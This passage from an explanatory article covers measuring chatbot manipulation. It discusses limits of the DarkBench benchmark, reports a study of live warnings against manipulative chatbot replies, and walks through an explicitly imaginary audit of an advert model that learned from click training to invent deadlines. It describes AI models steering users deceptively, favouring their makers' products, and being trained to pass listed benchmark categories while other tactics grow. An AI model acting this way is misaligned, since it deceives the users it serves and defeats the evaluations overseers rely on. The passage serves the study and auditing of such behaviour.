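The average across all categories was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The team wrote the prompts to provoke these patterns, so the rates don't estimate how often the patterns occur in normal use. The harmful generation category also includes much that is not an influence tactic.

The judges were themselves biased. The Gemini judge rated brand bias in Gemini models as less deceptive than the other two judges did. Human experts reviewed the samples to check the judges' accuracy, but the rates in the main results are not corrected for judge error.

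Kran and colleagues chose their categories mainly based on the incentives behind subscription chatbots, and they acknowledge that models built for other products may use different tactics. No category covers false deadlines or invented stock levels, for example. A developer could also train a model to do well on these six categories while its use of other tactics continued to grow.

The DarkBench paper concludes that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The benchmark tests only finished models, so it cannot show whether this preference was designed or came from the training data. Running the same prompts on a model before and after engagement training would give better evidence of whether the training increased the tactics.

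### Warning users during a conversation

A detector can also work on the user's side. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a classifier detects one of five DarkBench categories, which do not include user retention.

The team tested it with 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to be manipulative, and a decision followed each of those ten. They randomly assigned participants to five groups of 30.

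| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning had a statistically significant effect compared with no warning. When the chatbot promoted a hotel that had a lower rating and a higher price than its rival, half of the people who got no warning chose the promoted hotel, while 13% of those who got the simple warning did.

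People could flag suspicious messages throughout, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and no intervention significantly increased flagging. This is another reason not to rely on complaints to measure manipulation.

The classifier would probably be less useful in ordinary chats. In the group with simple warnings, it caught about 87% of the turns scripted to be manipulative but also flagged about 23% of the others. Ten of the 28 turns were manipulative, so roughly two-thirds of its warnings were right. If only 1% of turns were manipulative, the same error rates would make about 4% of the warnings right, and users might soon learn to ignore them. The script is an imperfect standard, since human coders saw a dark pattern in only 88% of the turns meant to have one. But they saw one in just 2% of the neutral turns, so most of the classifier's warnings on those turns were probably mistakes.

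The choices had no real consequences, and the main results cover only decisions that the chatbot had tried to steer, so they cannot show whether the warnings also put people off good advice. Because the researchers scripted the tactics, the study tests a defence against manipulation, not a way to detect whether a model has learned to manipulate.

### An audit of an imaginary advert model

Suppose an online shop has trained a model on clicks to write adverts, and an auditor wants to know whether it learned to invent deadlines. The auditor asks the shop for:

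- the model before and after click training, and the reward model;
- the instructions, training examples and reward rules, which would show whether anyone requested deadlines;
- the click comparisons used in training;
- a random sample of product prompts, with records of real offers and their end dates;
- purchases, refunds and complaints from customers randomly assigned to each model.

Before anyone sees the results, the auditor and the shop agree that an increase of 0.5 percentage points in the share of adverts with invented deadlines is unacceptable, because the shop publishes a million adverts a month and 5,000 more of them would mislead readers.

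Each model then writes one advert for each of 10,000 products. The auditor shuffles the adverts and has a judge model flag possible invented deadlines. People check every flagged advert against the offer records, along with 1,000 random unflagged adverts from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. In this made-up case, they find:

| | Before click training | After click training |
|---|---|---|
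| Adverts flagged by the judge | 575 | 800 |
| Flags confirmed by people | 80 | 240 |
| Misses found in 1,000 unflagged adverts | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated misses in all unflagged adverts | 19 | 55 |
| Estimated rate of invented deadlines | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The rate has risen by about 2.0 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 2.6). The number of flags rose by only 39%, although the true rate roughly tripled.

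To find the cause, the auditor scores 500 adverts with and without an invented deadline. If the deadline adds 0.2 points on average and β is 0.2, the KL penalty formula predicts that the rate of invented deadlines will rise from 1% to 2.7%, close to the measured 3.0%. The auditor also has the shop train a control copy of the model on the same comparisons, with the winners chosen at random. If the control copy's rate stays near 1%, the rise was probably caused by the clicks and not by further training alone.

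The auditor also searches the click data and the two models' adverts for tactics that nobody listed. The auditor then tests any new tactic separately on fresh products, because a pattern found by searching one sample often looks stronger there than it really is.

The shop follows this rule:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the increase in invented deadlines is above 0.5 points | Withdraw the model, even if sales have risen |
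| The interval includes 0.5 points | Test more adverts before using the model more widely |
| The whole interval is below 0.5 points | Pass the model for this tactic |
| Real deadlines, or other truthful tactics, become more common | Keep the model unless kept purchases per visitor fall or complaints rise |

Here the whole interval is above 0.5 points, so the shop withdraws the model. If the control copy also stayed near 1%, the shop should change the reward before training again, because rewarding the same clicks would probably lead the next model to invent deadlines too.
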